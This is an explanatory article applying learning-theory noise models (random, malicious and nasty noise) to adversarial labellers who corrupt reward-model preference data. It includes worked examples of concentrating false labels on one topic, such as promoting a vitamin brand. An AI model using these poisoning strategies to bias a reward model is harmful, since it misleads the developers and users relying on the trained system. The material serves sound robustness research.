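# How many adversarial labellers can a reward model tolerate? Angluin and Laird's noise models applied to preference data

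## What did Angluin and Laird model, and how does a reward model fit it?

A reward model is a program, nearly always a neural network, that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score, with higher scores for better responses. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning, where a language model generates responses and training adjusts it towards the ones that score well. This involves far more responses than people could read, so the developer collects a limited number of human judgements, fits a reward model to them, and uses that model to score the responses.

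In each comparison, a labeller judges which of two responses to a prompt is better. The labeller may be a contractor, a user of the product or another AI model. Many wrong labels are honest mistakes, since the task is often hard and the pay often poor. But a labeller can also mislabel on purpose, for example because a competitor is paying, or because the people behind a group of accounts want the finished product to recommend one brand of vitamins.

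How much adversarial labelling a reward model can tolerate is a fairly new question, but it is similar to one that computer scientists took up in 1985. They asked what fraction of a learner's examples can be false before the learner stops finding the right rule. The answers range from almost one half down to roughly the error rate one is willing to accept, depending mainly on how much control the adversary has over where the false examples fall.

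### How comparisons become scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. Suppose response A has reward r(A) and response B has reward r(B). The model assumes that

P(labeller prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

which is the logistic function of the difference between the two rewards. Equal rewards give a coin toss. If A leads by 1, the labeller prefers it 73% of the time. A lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt changes nothing.

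Training works backwards from the labels to the rewards. For each comparison the network scores both responses, the formula turns the two scores into a probability for the verdict that the labeller actually gave, and the loss is minus the logarithm of that probability:

loss = ln(1 + e^−(r(winner) − r(loser))).

The loss is 0.13 if the network scores the winner two points above the loser, and 2.13 if it scores the winner two points below. An optimiser adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over all the comparisons. This procedure treats honest and dishonest labels the same way, so a false label pushes the two scores in the wrong direction.

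### PAC learning

Determining how much false information a learner can tolerate requires a standard for what counts as learning. The usual standard is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, explain it with a customs official who wants to recognise smugglers on sight. During a training period, inspectors search every traveller, so the official sees what each one looks like and whether they were smuggling. After enough travellers, the official settles on a rule.

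The rule may be wrong about some travellers, and the target error ε is the largest fraction of mistakes the official will accept. The travellers seen during training may also be so unusual that they would mislead anybody, and δ is the largest probability of this that the official will accept. In Angluin and Laird's example, ε is 0.2 and δ is 0.02, so the official wants to be 98% sure of getting a rule that is right about at least 80% of travellers.

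More exactly, there is an unknown distribution D over examples and an unknown target rule that gives each example its correct label. The learner receives m independent draws from D with their labels and must return a rule h such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(h disagrees with the target on a new draw from D) ≤ ε.

This has to hold for every distribution D and every target in the class of rules under consideration. That is a strong requirement, but it is easier to meet because the rule is tested on the same D it was trained on. There is therefore no guarantee that the official's rule will work at another border crossing, where the distribution may differ.

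With a finite list of N rules and perfect labels, a learner can draw m = (1/ε) ln(N/δ) random examples and pick any rule that agrees with all of them. A rule whose error exceeds ε agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε. The probability that it agrees with all m is therefore below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm) = δ/N. There are at most N − 1 such rules, so the chance that any of them agrees with all m examples is below δ. For a thousand candidate rules, the official needs 55 travellers.

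If a learner rejects every rule that contradicts a label, a single wrong label makes it reject the correct rule. Angluin and Laird instead have the learner choose the rule that contradicts the fewest labels in the sample, an approach called minimum disagreement.

### A reward model as a classifier

Reward modelling fits this frame easily. Each example is a comparison between two responses to a prompt, given in some order, and its label is + if the first response won and − if the second did. The rule predicts + when the reward model scores the first response higher and − when it scores the second higher. The class of rules contains every such rule that the network could produce under some setting of its weights. The target error ε is the share of new comparisons that the reward model may rank wrongly, so an ε of 0.1 means 90% accuracy against correct labels. Developers measure something similar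 when they report accuracy on held-out comparisons, but the held-out labels usually come from the same labellers as the training labels and may be wrong in the same ways.

Angluin and Laird thought their main noise model suited a setting in which a reliable mechanism selects the examples and a separate, error-prone one classifies them. An ordinary annotation job fits the model well in this respect, because the developer picks the prompts and samples the responses, and the labeller only chooses one of the responses.

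A reward model fits the theory less well in other respects. The theory assumes that every comparison has a correct answer and that some rule in the class gets them all right. A rule based on scores must be transitive, so it cannot rank A over B, B over C and C over A. If people's considered preferences form such a cycle, no reward function fits them, and the reward model will get some comparisons wrong even with no adversarial labellers.

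Honest disagreement is harder to fit, because under Bradley–Terry the labels are random even when everyone tells the truth. The natural fix is to define the correct label as the one most honest labellers would give, which is the sign of the true reward difference. Honest labellers then give the opposite label 27% of the time when the responses' true rewards differ by one point, 5% of the time when they differ by three, and nearly half the time when they are almost tied. This noise rate never exceeds one half, but it varies from one comparison to the next, which Angluin and Laird's random model does not allow.

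This noise is close to what learning theorists call Massart or bounded noise. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) defines it as noise whose flipping probability may depend on the example but must stay below a fixed bound that is itself less than one half. Bradley–Terry satisfies this only if near-ties are kept out of the data, since the flipping probability approaches one half as a pair approaches a tie. Here, the corruption rate η measures only corruption, which is added to any honest disagreement.

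The sample sizes do not carry over well either. A neural network has no useful finite list of N rules. For infinite classes, the theory replaces ln N with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of examples that the class can label in every possible way. For a network with billions of parameters, the resulting guarantees require far more comparisons than anyone collects. The ceilings on η carry over better because they depend on whether the corrupted data can still distinguish the right rule from a bad one. If the data cannot, collecting more of the same does not help.

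### Who introduced which kind of noise

Later writers mostly remember Angluin and Laird for random errors, though the history is more complicated. For example, *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites them for the canonical "benign" noise model and cites others for the adversarial models.

Before Angluin and Laird's work, Valiant (1985), in *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*, extended his learning algorithms to tolerate errors chosen by an adversary. For each example, independently, the learner gets a correct one with probability 1 − η, and with probability η the adversary supplies any example with any label. Valiant's algorithms tolerated only a low rate of such errors, and he suspected that learning "is only feasible with very low error rates" (quoted in Kearns and Li, *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*).

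Angluin and Laird studied learning from examples with random label errors rather than malicious ones. Their Classification Noise Process draws a correctly labelled example and then flips its label with probability η, independently each time. Angluin and Laird showed that any error rate below one half is tolerable, given enough examples.

The paper is best known for that result, but section 4 also defines an Adversarial Noise Process, in which an adversary may entirely replace a randomly selected fraction η of the examples. This adversary may know the target rule, the history of the run, and the learner's settings, including ε and δ. In the customs example, smugglers now sometimes carry nothing or plant goods on other people to confuse the official in training. This is Valiant's malicious model under another name, and Angluin and Laird credit him with it. They add the result that the method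 of minimum disagreement can still tell the target from a bad rule as long as η stays below ε/(1 + ε), which is slightly less than the target error ε.

Kearns and Li proved that this adversarial limit is tight, meaning that for nearly any class of rules worth learning, no algorithm can do better. Their proof circulated as a Harvard technical report in 1987, and Angluin and Laird's 1988 paper cites it. Angluin and Laird deserve part of the credit for showing what is possible below the limit. Kearns and Li's survey of earlier work mentions them only for the non-malicious model, which may be why their paper is known mainly for that model.

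Valiant's adversary can rewrite the whole example. Robert Sloan studied a weaker adversary who can change only the label, first in a 1988 conference paper and again in *Four types of noise in data for PAC learning* (1995). In *Corrigendum to Types of Noise in Data for Concept Learning* (1992), Sloan withdrew an algorithm from the 1988 paper. That algorithm dealt with malicious errors in an example's attributes, and the label-only model does not depend on it.

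In all of these models, chance decides which examples are corrupted. *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 1999) instead lets an adversary look at the complete sample, choose which examples to remove, and replace them with others.

### Five noise models

Two questions separate the models: who picks the examples that go bad, and how much of each example the corruption can touch.

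| Noise model | Who chooses which examples are corrupted | What the corruption may change |
|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | Chance, with probability η for each example | The label, which always flips |
| Malicious classification noise | Chance, with probability η for each example | The label, if the adversary decides to flip it |
| Malicious noise | Chance, with probability η for each example | The whole example, content and label |
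| Nasty classification noise | The adversary, who sees the whole sample and picks a fraction η | The label |
| Nasty noise | The adversary, who sees the whole sample and picks a fraction η | The whole example, content and label |

Nasty noise is at least as hard on the learner as any other noise model in the table, and random classification noise is the mildest. The models in between are only partially ordered. A malicious adversary can replace an example's content as well as its label, but only in examples selected at random. A nasty classification adversary chooses which examples to corrupt but can change only their labels. The definitions alone don't settle which of these two is stronger.

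Blanc and colleagues identify two advantages that the nasty adversary has over the malicious one. First, it can delete the examples that would have revealed the right answer, while a malicious adversary in effect only adds bad examples to an honest random sample. Second, it sees the whole sample before choosing what to corrupt, while a malicious adversary has to decide on each example as it arrives, without seeing later ones. An adversary can have the second advantage without the first. Under what Blanc and colleagues call strong malicious noise, the adversary sees the whole sample before deciding what to write, but coin tosses still determine which examples it can corrupt. A contractor who receives a random batch of work and submits it all at once is in roughly this position.

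In Bshouty and colleagues' definition, η is the fraction of examples the adversary can corrupt on average. The actual number out of m examples follows a binomial distribution, and the adversary chooses which ones to corrupt. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) keeps this convention. It covers both nasty classification noise and a close relative called agnostic noise, in which the adversary has to commit to a corrupted labelling rule before the sample is drawn.

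Authors disagree on what "malicious classification noise" means. Jabbari, Holte and Zilles, in *PAC-Learning with General Class Noise Models*, credit it to Sloan and describe it as noise whose rate may differ from instance to instance under a common upper bound, but later they list it among the models whose rate does not depend on the instance. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks* also cites Sloan, but for bounded noise, which is the same as Jabbari and colleagues' first description. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, treats bounded noise and malicious classification noise as separate models. Under malicious classification noise, a coin toss determines whether the adversary can act on an example, and the adversary then decides whether to flip the label.

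The table uses Diochnos's meaning. The two readings are closer than the confusion between them suggests. Suppose that whenever the coin allows it, the adversary flips the label of x with some probability q(x). The label is then wrong with probability η·q(x), which varies with x and never exceeds η, as in Jabbari and colleagues' first description. The coin-toss version also lets the adversary base each decision on earlier examples and on the labels it has already flipped, as a human labeller with a plan could.

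### A dataset with 5,000 bad comparisons

Suppose a developer has 100,000 comparisons, of which 5% are corrupt, so η = 0.05. For simplicity, assume the other 95,000 labels are all correct, with no honest disagreement. If each comparison is corrupted independently with probability 0.05, the number of corrupt comparisons will average 5,000, with a standard deviation of about 70, so the difference between exactly 5% and 5% on average can be ignored.

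The 5,000 could have come about in different ways. A bug in the annotation tool might swap the left and right responses on one click in twenty, which is random classification noise. Or the tool might work, but 5,000 of the comparisons it assigns at random might go to people who label in bad faith. Those people can answer honestly about cooking and lie about vitamins, which makes the noise malicious classification noise. If the developer lets contributors write their own prompts and supply both responses, the same people can submit comparisons that no honest user would have produced, which is malicious noise.

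In nasty classification noise, someone with access to the finished file reads all 100,000 comparisons, works out which labels matter most for the outcome he wants, and flips 5,000 of those. If he can also rewrite the prompts and responses, this is called nasty noise.

An auditor who knew the truth about every comparison would report the same corruption rate in each case, but the developer wants to know the smallest ε that the trained reward model can be relied on to reach. The 5% is a share of comparisons. We can't yet tell from it how many labellers were acting in bad faith, because some people label fifty comparisons and others label five thousand.

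## How much corruption is tolerable when chance decides where it falls?

If corruption strikes comparisons at random, 5,000 false labels in 100,000 do little harm. Suppose a developer is choosing among a million rules, one of which is correct. Angluin and Laird's bound implies that, with at least 95% probability, the rule that contradicts the fewest labels is wrong on at most 2.1% of new comparisons. More training comparisons push that limit towards zero. A higher corruption rate requires more data, and learning becomes impossible only when the rate reaches one half.

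### The gap between the correct rule and a bad one

Start with random classification noise, where a faulty tool flips each label independently with probability η. Let d be the share of comparisons on which some rule differs from the correct one. The rule contradicts a recorded label if the rule is wrong and the label is right, which has probability d(1 − η), or if the rule is right and the label is wrong, which has probability (1 − d)η. Together,

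P(rule contradicts label) = d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

The correct rule has d = 0, so it contradicts a fraction η of the labels on average. A bad rule, meaning one with d above ε, contradicts more than η + ε(1 − 2η) on average. The gap is therefore at least s = ε(1 − 2η), which is positive whenever η is below one half.

At η = 1/2 the gap is zero. Every rule then contradicts half the labels, so no amount of data can help. Above one half, a case Angluin and Laird leave out, the gap changes sign. The best-fitting rule is then the opposite of the correct one, and a reward model trained on such labels would rank responses in reverse order.

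The remaining question is how large a sample has to be before the gap shows. Draw a line halfway across it, at η + s/2. Minimum disagreement can pick a bad rule only if the correct rule's observed disagreement rate climbs to the line or some bad rule's observed rate drops to it. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent trials strays from its expected value, and here it puts the probability of such a slip at no more than e^(−ms²/2) for any one rule. Setting this equal to δ/(2N) and solving for m gives

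m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²).

With that many comparisons, the probability that the correct rule disagrees with too many labels is at most δ/2, and the probability that any of the bad rules, at most N − 1 in number, disagrees with too few is less than δ/2. The total probability of failure is therefore below δ. This is Angluin and Laird's Theorem 2. A developer who doesn't know η can use any upper bound on it below one half in the formula.

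For a million rules, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the numbers are:

| Corruption rate η | Labels the correct rule contradicts | Labels a rule with 10% error contradicts | Comparisons that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 18% | about 5,500 |
| 0.40 | 40% | 42% | about 87,500 |
| 0.45 | 45% | 46% | about 350,000 |
| 0.49 | 49% | 49.2% | about 8,750,000 |

Halving the distance between the noise rate and one half quadruples the required sample size. But the sample size grows only with the logarithm of N, the number of rules, so squaring N less than doubles it.

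Angluin and Laird also showed how to find the upper bound on η from the sample. The correct rule contradicts a fraction η of labels on average and every other rule contradicts at least as many, so the smallest disagreement rate over all the rules estimates η. Their procedure first guesses that η is below 1/4 and checks whether the smallest observed rate is safely below the guess. If it isn't, the procedure draws a larger sample and tries 3/8, then 7/16, halving the distance to 1/2 each time. With η = 0.4 it stops, with high probability, by the fourth guess, 15/32. On preference data, the estimate combines honest disagreement and corruption, so a developer whose best reward model contradicts a quarter of the labels can't conclude that anyone acted in bad faith.

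### When the adversary decides whether to flip

Under malicious classification noise, the adversary gains control of each label with probability η and decides whether to flip it. This choice does not lower the limit on η, even though the adversary can save its flips for the comparisons that matter most.

Where the correct rule and a given bad rule agree, they contradict the same labels, so only the comparisons where they differ affect which one fits better. On those comparisons, each true label counts against the bad rule and each false label counts against the correct one, so the bad rule fits at least as well only if at least half of the labels are false. The adversary does best by flipping every label there that it gets the chance to flip, but on average these make up only a fraction η of the labels, which is less than half. The more comparisons the two rules differ on, the less likely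 it is that the fraction reaches half by luck. Seeing the whole sample before deciding doesn't help the adversary, because the argument already assumes the most damaging flips.

In terms of the derivation above, no comparison has a false label with probability above η, so the gap ε(1 − 2η) survives. The argument also yields a smaller sample size. If k comparisons fall in the region, Hoeffding's inequality puts the adversary's chance of controlling half of them at no more than e^(−k(1−2η)²/2). Averaging over k, which follows a binomial distribution with a mean of at least εm, and adding up over all the bad rules gives

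m = ln(N/δ) / (ε(1 − e^(−(1−2η)²/2))).

For the same million rules, this bound is about 600 comparisons at η = 0.1, 8,500 at 0.4 and 34,000 at 0.45. It grows with 1/ε, whereas the bound in Theorem 2 grows with 1/ε². Angluin and Laird mention that Laird's 1987 dissertation had already improved the random-noise bound in this way. For the developer's 100,000 comparisons with η = 0.05, the improved bound lowers the guaranteed error from 2.1% to about 0.05%.

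The one-half limit also applies to a class with infinitely many rules, although neither formula applies directly. Jabbari and colleagues note that every PAC-learnable class stays learnable under both random and malicious classification noise if the rates are below one half. An adversary who can rewrite whole examples, however, defeats the learner at a rate of about ε.

Learning theorists now mostly study this setting as Massart noise, a bounded noise model named after a 2006 paper by Pascal Massart and Élodie Nédélec. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) explains that it is equivalent to Sloan's adversarial model. Results about Massart noise therefore apply to bad-faith labellers if they receive their comparisons at random.

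### Honest disagreement lowers the ceiling

The calculations so far assume that every uncorrupted label is correct. Under the Bradley–Terry model, honest labellers also get a comparison wrong with some probability h. How this affects the ceiling on tolerable corruption depends on how the corruption changes labels.

A faulty tool flips labels whether they are right or wrong, so it sometimes corrects a wrong one. If a label arrives wrong with probability h and the tool flips it with probability η, it ends up wrong with probability h + η(1 − 2h). This stays below one half as long as h and η both do, so the ceiling on η is still one half. However, the initial errors multiply the gap between the final error rate and one half by 1 − 2h, so the developer needs more comparisons.

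An adversary who knows the right answer will simply give the wrong one every time. The label is then wrong with probability (1 − η)h + η, and this reaches one half when

η = (1 − 2h) / (2(1 − h)).

If the better response leads by three points of reward, honest labellers err 5% of the time and the adversary needs control of about 47% of the labels to reverse the majority. With a lead of one point, honest labellers err 27% of the time and the adversary needs 32%. With a lead of a tenth of a point, the adversary needs less than 5%. A corruption rate that is harmless on clear comparisons can therefore reverse the majority on close ones. Reversing a near-tie loses little reward, but it counts in ε as much as any other mistake.

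This also affects which version of Massart's model fits preference data. Computer scientists usually require the noise bound to be strictly below one half. Diakonikolas and Kane (2020), in *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, note that the original definition allows exactly one half, and *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution* (2021) adopts that wider version. The wider version covers honest labellers and near-ties, but not comparisons where the adversary has pushed the probability of a wrong label above one half.

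### Fewer than half the labels wrong, and the wrong rule fits better

Learning can fail even when fewer than half of the labels are wrong. Angluin and Laird show this with a distribution over only two examples. One has probability 0.1 and an error rate of 0.6, and the other has probability 0.9 and an error rate of 0.48. The mean error rate is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.48 = 0.492, which is below one half.

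Suppose 10,000 of the developer's 100,000 comparisons are about vitamins, with 6,000 labelled falsely, and the other 90,000 are about cooking, with 43,200 labelled falsely. The correct rule contradicts all 49,200 false labels. A rule that is right about cooking and backwards about vitamins contradicts the same 43,200 cooking labels but only the 4,000 true vitamin labels, for a total of 47,200. Minimum disagreement therefore selects the backwards rule, and would still do so with a hundred times as much data. The backwards rule also does better on held-out labels from the same people, agreeing with 52.8% of them, compared with 50.8% for the correct rule.

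Even if every cooking label were true, the correct rule would still lose, with 6,000 contradictions to the competing rule's 4,000. The mean error rate would then be only 6%.

A better learning algorithm would not help the developer, because the same vitamin labels would arise if the backwards answers were correct and 40% of labels were false. Jabbari and colleagues prove that when two rules lead to identical noisy data, no learner can tell them apart, however many examples it gets. They also prove that the learner cannot guarantee an error below half the share of examples on which the rules differ, which is 5% here. For finite sets of examples, they prove that this problem can be overcome if the example alone determines whether its noise rate is above or below one half. But a developer who knew that most vitamin labels were false could reverse them without the theorem.

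The one-half limit therefore applies to each comparison separately. Random assignment keeps a small adversarial group below that limit, because a group that controls 6% of all labels then controls about 6% of the labels on vitamin questions too. If labellers can pick their own tasks, or the platform routes health questions to a few of them, errors can cluster by topic and the guarantee no longer holds.

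### Finding the rule

These results concern whether the data contain enough information to identify a good rule. Finding that rule is a separate computational problem, and it is hard when the method is minimum disagreement.

Suppose each rule is a list of yes/no checks, and the first response wins if it passes every check on the list. With twenty possible checks there are about a million lists, and a computer can try them all. With a hundred possible checks, Theorem 2 requires 365,000 comparisons at η = 0.4, only about four times as many as with twenty, but there are 2^100 lists, which is too many to try.

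Angluin and Laird prove that for rules of this kind it is NP-complete to decide whether any list contradicts at most c labels. Their proof encodes the vertex cover problem, which asks whether some c points of a network touch all of its links. Each point becomes a check. For each point, the sample contains one positive example that fails only that point's check. For each link, it contains many copies of a negative example that fails the checks at both ends. A list that contradicts at most c labels must include the check for at least one end of every link, so its checks form a vertex cover. A fast method for finding the list with the fewest contradictions would therefore solve vertex cover quickly, and so every problem in NP.

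But a learner needs only a good list, not the one with the fewest contradictions. With clean labels, it can start with every check and delete any that a winning response fails. The textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* shows that one false label can make this method permanently delete a correct check. Angluin and Laird's efficient algorithm instead looks at all the comparisons that fail a given check and measures the fraction labelled positive. If the check belongs on the correct list, all of these comparisons are truly negative, so only a fraction η of them are labelled positive. If the check would do harm, the fraction is noticeably higher. For a hundred checks, the algorithm computes a hundred fractions and doesn't have to search through the possible lists.

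Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, turned this into a general method. A statistical-query algorithm uses only approximate proportions, such as how often the longer response wins, rather than individual examples. If random noise flips each label with probability η, a true proportion p becomes η + (1 − 2η)p, and the learner can solve for p. With η = 0.2, a true proportion of 0.7 becomes 0.62, and (0.62 − 0.2)/0.6 recovers 0.7. If η is unknown, the learner tries a grid of values and keeps the resulting rule that best fits a large noisy sample.

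Kearns proved that any class efficiently learnable from statistical queries, which return approximate proportions rather than individual examples, is also efficiently learnable under random noise at any rate below one half. This covered practically every class then known to be efficiently learnable from clean labels. The notable exception is parity, where the label depends on whether an odd number of chosen features are present. A learner can work out the parity rule from clean labels with simple algebra, but can learn almost nothing about it from proportions.

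The correction fails when an adversary chooses which labels to flip. Suppose again that the longer response truly wins 70% of the time, and that the adversary controls a random 20% of labels. The adversary can lower the observed figure to 56% by flipping only labels where the longer response won, or raise it to 76% by flipping only those where it lost. No formula can recover the true 70% from the observed figure alone.

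### Linear rewards under Massart noise

Most of the work on efficient learning under Massart noise concerns halfspaces, which are rules that predict + if a weighted sum of features exceeds a threshold. A linear reward model, which scores a response by a weighted sum of its features, produces a halfspace because it prefers A to B exactly when the weighted sum of the differences in their features is positive. A neural reward model also produces a halfspace if training adjusts only its last layer.

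Polynomial-time algorithms for learning halfspaces with random noise date from the 1990s, but progress on Massart noise was much slower. In 1988 Sloan asked whether an efficient algorithm existed even for simple "or" rules, a special case of halfspaces. Thirty years later, nobody could show how to reach 49% error efficiently when the noise rate was 1%.

Diakonikolas and colleagues solved this in 2019. Their algorithm finds a first linear rule by minimising a convex (bowl-shaped) penalty, which a computer can do reliably. That rule may be poor overall, but they prove that, among the comparisons it decides by more than some threshold, it contradicts at most a fraction η + ε of the labels. The algorithm sets those comparisons aside, keeps the rule's predictions for them and starts again on the rest.

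The repetition is necessary because, for every convex penalty, the paper constructs data on which minimising that penalty once gives a rule hardly better than guessing, even when no comparison is close. The Bradley–Terry logistic loss is such a penalty when rewards are linear.

One problem for reward modelling is that the guaranteed error of η + ε is measured against the noisy labels. Against the correct answers, the guarantee is 2η + ε. With 5% corruption, the error may therefore stay near 10% however much data the developer collects, even though the data would support an error near zero.

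The other problem is that the output is a sequence of linear rules with thresholds, which need not correspond to any reward function. Suppose the first rule gives responses A, B and C scores of 0, 1 and 2 and decides a comparison only when the scores differ by more than 1.5, while the second gives them 2, 1 and 0 and decides the rest. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Such a cycle may be acceptable in a classifier, but reinforcement learning needs a score for each response.

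Diakonikolas and Kane give strong evidence that no efficient algorithm can eliminate the remaining error. They prove that no efficient statistical-query algorithm can guarantee an error below a constant fraction of η, even if the adversary flips so few labels that the correct rule still matches almost all the labels. When η is near one half, the bound is close to η. Their proof constructs inputs whose low-order averages all look like those of Gaussian data, so the queries an efficient algorithm can make provide almost no information about the rule.

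Real responses are unlikely to be such a hard case. *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* (2020) describes a line of work whose polynomial-time algorithms can get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error when inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. The features of real responses are surely not spread evenly either, and it is hard to say which of the two cases they resemble more.

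### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Many hardness results in computer science rest on unproven assumptions, and one of the most popular, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, turned out to be false in October 2026. It held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables, n. OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm that takes 2^O(n log log n/√log n) steps, up to a polynomial factor, and Anthropic refuted it independently in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on his blog Computational Complexity, that results that assumed the hypothesis lose their support but may still be true.

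OpenAI's claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) does not affect the results on noisy labels. The NP-completeness of minimum disagreement rules out a polynomial-time method only if P ≠ NP, and Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) lists P versus NP among the problems still open. The stronger claim that such searches must take fully exponential time is in doubt, but that makes no practical difference for now. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

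Diakonikolas and Kane's lower bound needs no unproved assumption, but it covers only statistical-query algorithms. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) covers every polynomial-time algorithm, but assumes that Learning with Errors, a problem about noisy linear equations used in encryption, takes close to exponential time. Under that assumption, again, no efficient learner can guarantee an error below a constant fraction of η. The new algorithm does not undermine the assumption, because it speeds up k-SAT and not NP problems in general. Translating another problem into 3-SAT usually adds so many variables that the speedup disappears.

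## What if the adversary chooses which comparisons to corrupt?

The one-half limit assumes that the adversary's labels are spread randomly over all topics. An adversary who controls 5% of all labels and can put them all into vitamin questions may outnumber the honest labellers on that topic. The tolerable corruption rate then falls from one half to about the error rate the developer will accept, or even to half that error rate.

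A contributor who writes his own comparisons can concentrate the damage in this way, which is called malicious noise. Someone who edits the finished file can do the same, which is called nasty noise, or nasty classification noise if he can change only the labels.

### Forged comparisons

Angluin and Laird need only a few lines to show when minimum disagreement survives malicious noise. The correct rule agrees with every genuine record, so on average it contradicts at most a fraction η of the file. A rule with error ε contradicts a fraction ε of the genuine records, which make up 1 − η of the file. The adversary has no power over genuine records, so it can't bring the bad rule's total below ε(1 − η). Given enough data, the correct rule therefore fits better if η < ε(1 − η), which is the same as

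η < ε / (1 + ε).

For a target error of 10%, the limit on corruption is 9.1%. The same formula shows that a developer with unlimited data can reach any error above η/(1 − η). That bound is 5.3% with 5% corruption and 50%, the same as random guessing, with one third of the records forged.

A finite file gives a slightly weaker guarantee. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 records are forged and the developer is again choosing among a million rules. By Hoeffding's inequality, there is at most a 5% chance that some rule with an error above 6.2% contradicts 5,000 or fewer of the 95,000 genuine records. The correct rule contradicts none of the genuine records and at most 5,000 forged ones, so with at least 95% probability, minimum disagreement returns a rule with an error of at most 6.2%.

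Getting from there to 5.3% takes a lot of data. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* gives the number of examples needed in terms of Δ, the distance between η and ε/(1 + ε). Every learner needs on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where d is the VC dimension, and minimum disagreement can need dε/Δ² when Δ is small compared with ε. With 5% corruption, lowering the target error from 6% to 5.5% cuts Δ to about a third, so minimum disagreement needs about nine times as much data. The paper also gives a better algorithm for one family of classes, for which the part of the data requirement that depends on d only triples.

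A developer with a looser error target doesn't need the best-fitting rule. Kearns and Li prove that if η is below ε/4, any rule that contradicts at most a fraction ε/2 of a large enough sample meets the target. On average, the correct rule contradicts less than ε/4 of the labels and a rule that misses the target contradicts more than 3ε/4, so a cutoff at ε/2 separates them. With 5% corruption and a target error of 24%, a reward model would pass if it contradicted no more than 12% of its training labels, though honest disagreement alone could exceed that on real preference data.

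### Two reward functions, one file

Kearns and Li prove that no learner can beat ε/(1 + ε). They find two rules and an adversary such that the learner sees the same data whichever rule is correct.

Suppose two reward functions agree on everything except questions about vitamins, which make up 5% of genuine traffic. One gives a higher score to the response that suggests a blood test, and the other to the response that recommends a particular brand. The adversary submits ordinary-looking vitamin comparisons and labels them according to whichever function is wrong.

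Suppose η is 4.76%. Then about 95,238 of 100,000 records are genuine, and 5% of those, or 4,762, concern vitamins. The remaining 4,762 records are forged and also concern vitamins. If the first function is correct, the genuine vitamin records favour the blood test and the forged ones favour the brand. If the second is correct, the reverse is true. Either way, the file contains 4,762 vitamin records on each side, and nothing in the file distinguishes the genuine ones from the forged. The developer can only guess which function is correct, and a wrong guess means an error of 5%.

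For a topic with share ε, the genuine records on the topic equal the forged ones when (1 − η)ε = η, which again gives η = ε/(1 + ε). An adversary with a higher rate can submit honest records at random part of the time, which lowers its effective rate to this balance point. More data doesn't help, because it arrives in the same proportions, and neither does more computing power.

The published proof uses only four examples and two rules, which agree on one positive and one negative example and disagree on the other two. Kearns and Li's result covers every class that contains such a pair, and a reward network of any size can surely represent one. They require an error strictly below ε, so a corruption rate exactly at the limit is already too high.

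### Editing the finished file

The forger has to add a new record for every genuine vitamin record. Someone who can edit the finished file does more damage with the same effort, because flipping a label both removes a true label and adds a false one.

Suppose that vitamins make up 10% of traffic, so the file holds 10,000 vitamin comparisons. An adversary who flips a random half of them changes 5% of all the labels and leaves 5,000 vitamin labels on each side. The file would look the same if the other reward function were correct. The developer has to guess again, but a wrong guess now means an error of 10%. In general, an adversary who corrupts a fraction η of the labels can erase all the information about a topic that makes up 2η of the traffic.

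The adversary can't force an error much above 2η, because minimum disagreement, which picks the rule that contradicts the fewest labels, can get arbitrarily close to 2η with enough comparisons. A rule with an error above 2η contradicts more than a fraction 2η of the original labels, up to sampling error. The adversary can remove contradictions on at most a fraction η of the labels, so the rule still contradicts more than η of them, while the correct rule contradicts at most η. The same argument holds if the adversary can replace whole records, so rewriting prompts and responses gives it no advantage here. With 100,000 comparisons, a million rules and exactly 5,000 corrupt records, the guaranteed error is 10.9% whether the adversary changes only labels or whole records.

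Bshouty and colleagues proved that under nasty noise at rate η, no algorithm can guarantee an error below 2η for any non-trivial class, but any class with a finite VC dimension can be learned to any error above 2η.

Kearns and Li had already remarked that their results also cover an adversary who modifies a fixed fraction of the sample in any way it likes, rather than working record by record. Their example is an error burst, when faulty equipment garbles everything for a short time. In annotation, a burst might be a hijacked account that submits 5,000 bad comparisons in one afternoon. The remark can't apply to the exact limit of ε/(1 + ε), since an adversary who picks its records can already defeat the learner by corrupting a fraction ε/2 of them. But it does hold for the ε/4 guarantee. A bad rule contradicts about a fraction ε or more of the original records, and the adversary can alter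 less than ε/4 of all records, so more than 3ε/4 still contradict the rule.

### Tossing a coin

The limits η/(1 − η) and 2η both assume the learned rule always gives the same answer to the same comparison. Blanc worked out the best possible errors for rules that may answer at random, which are considerably lower.

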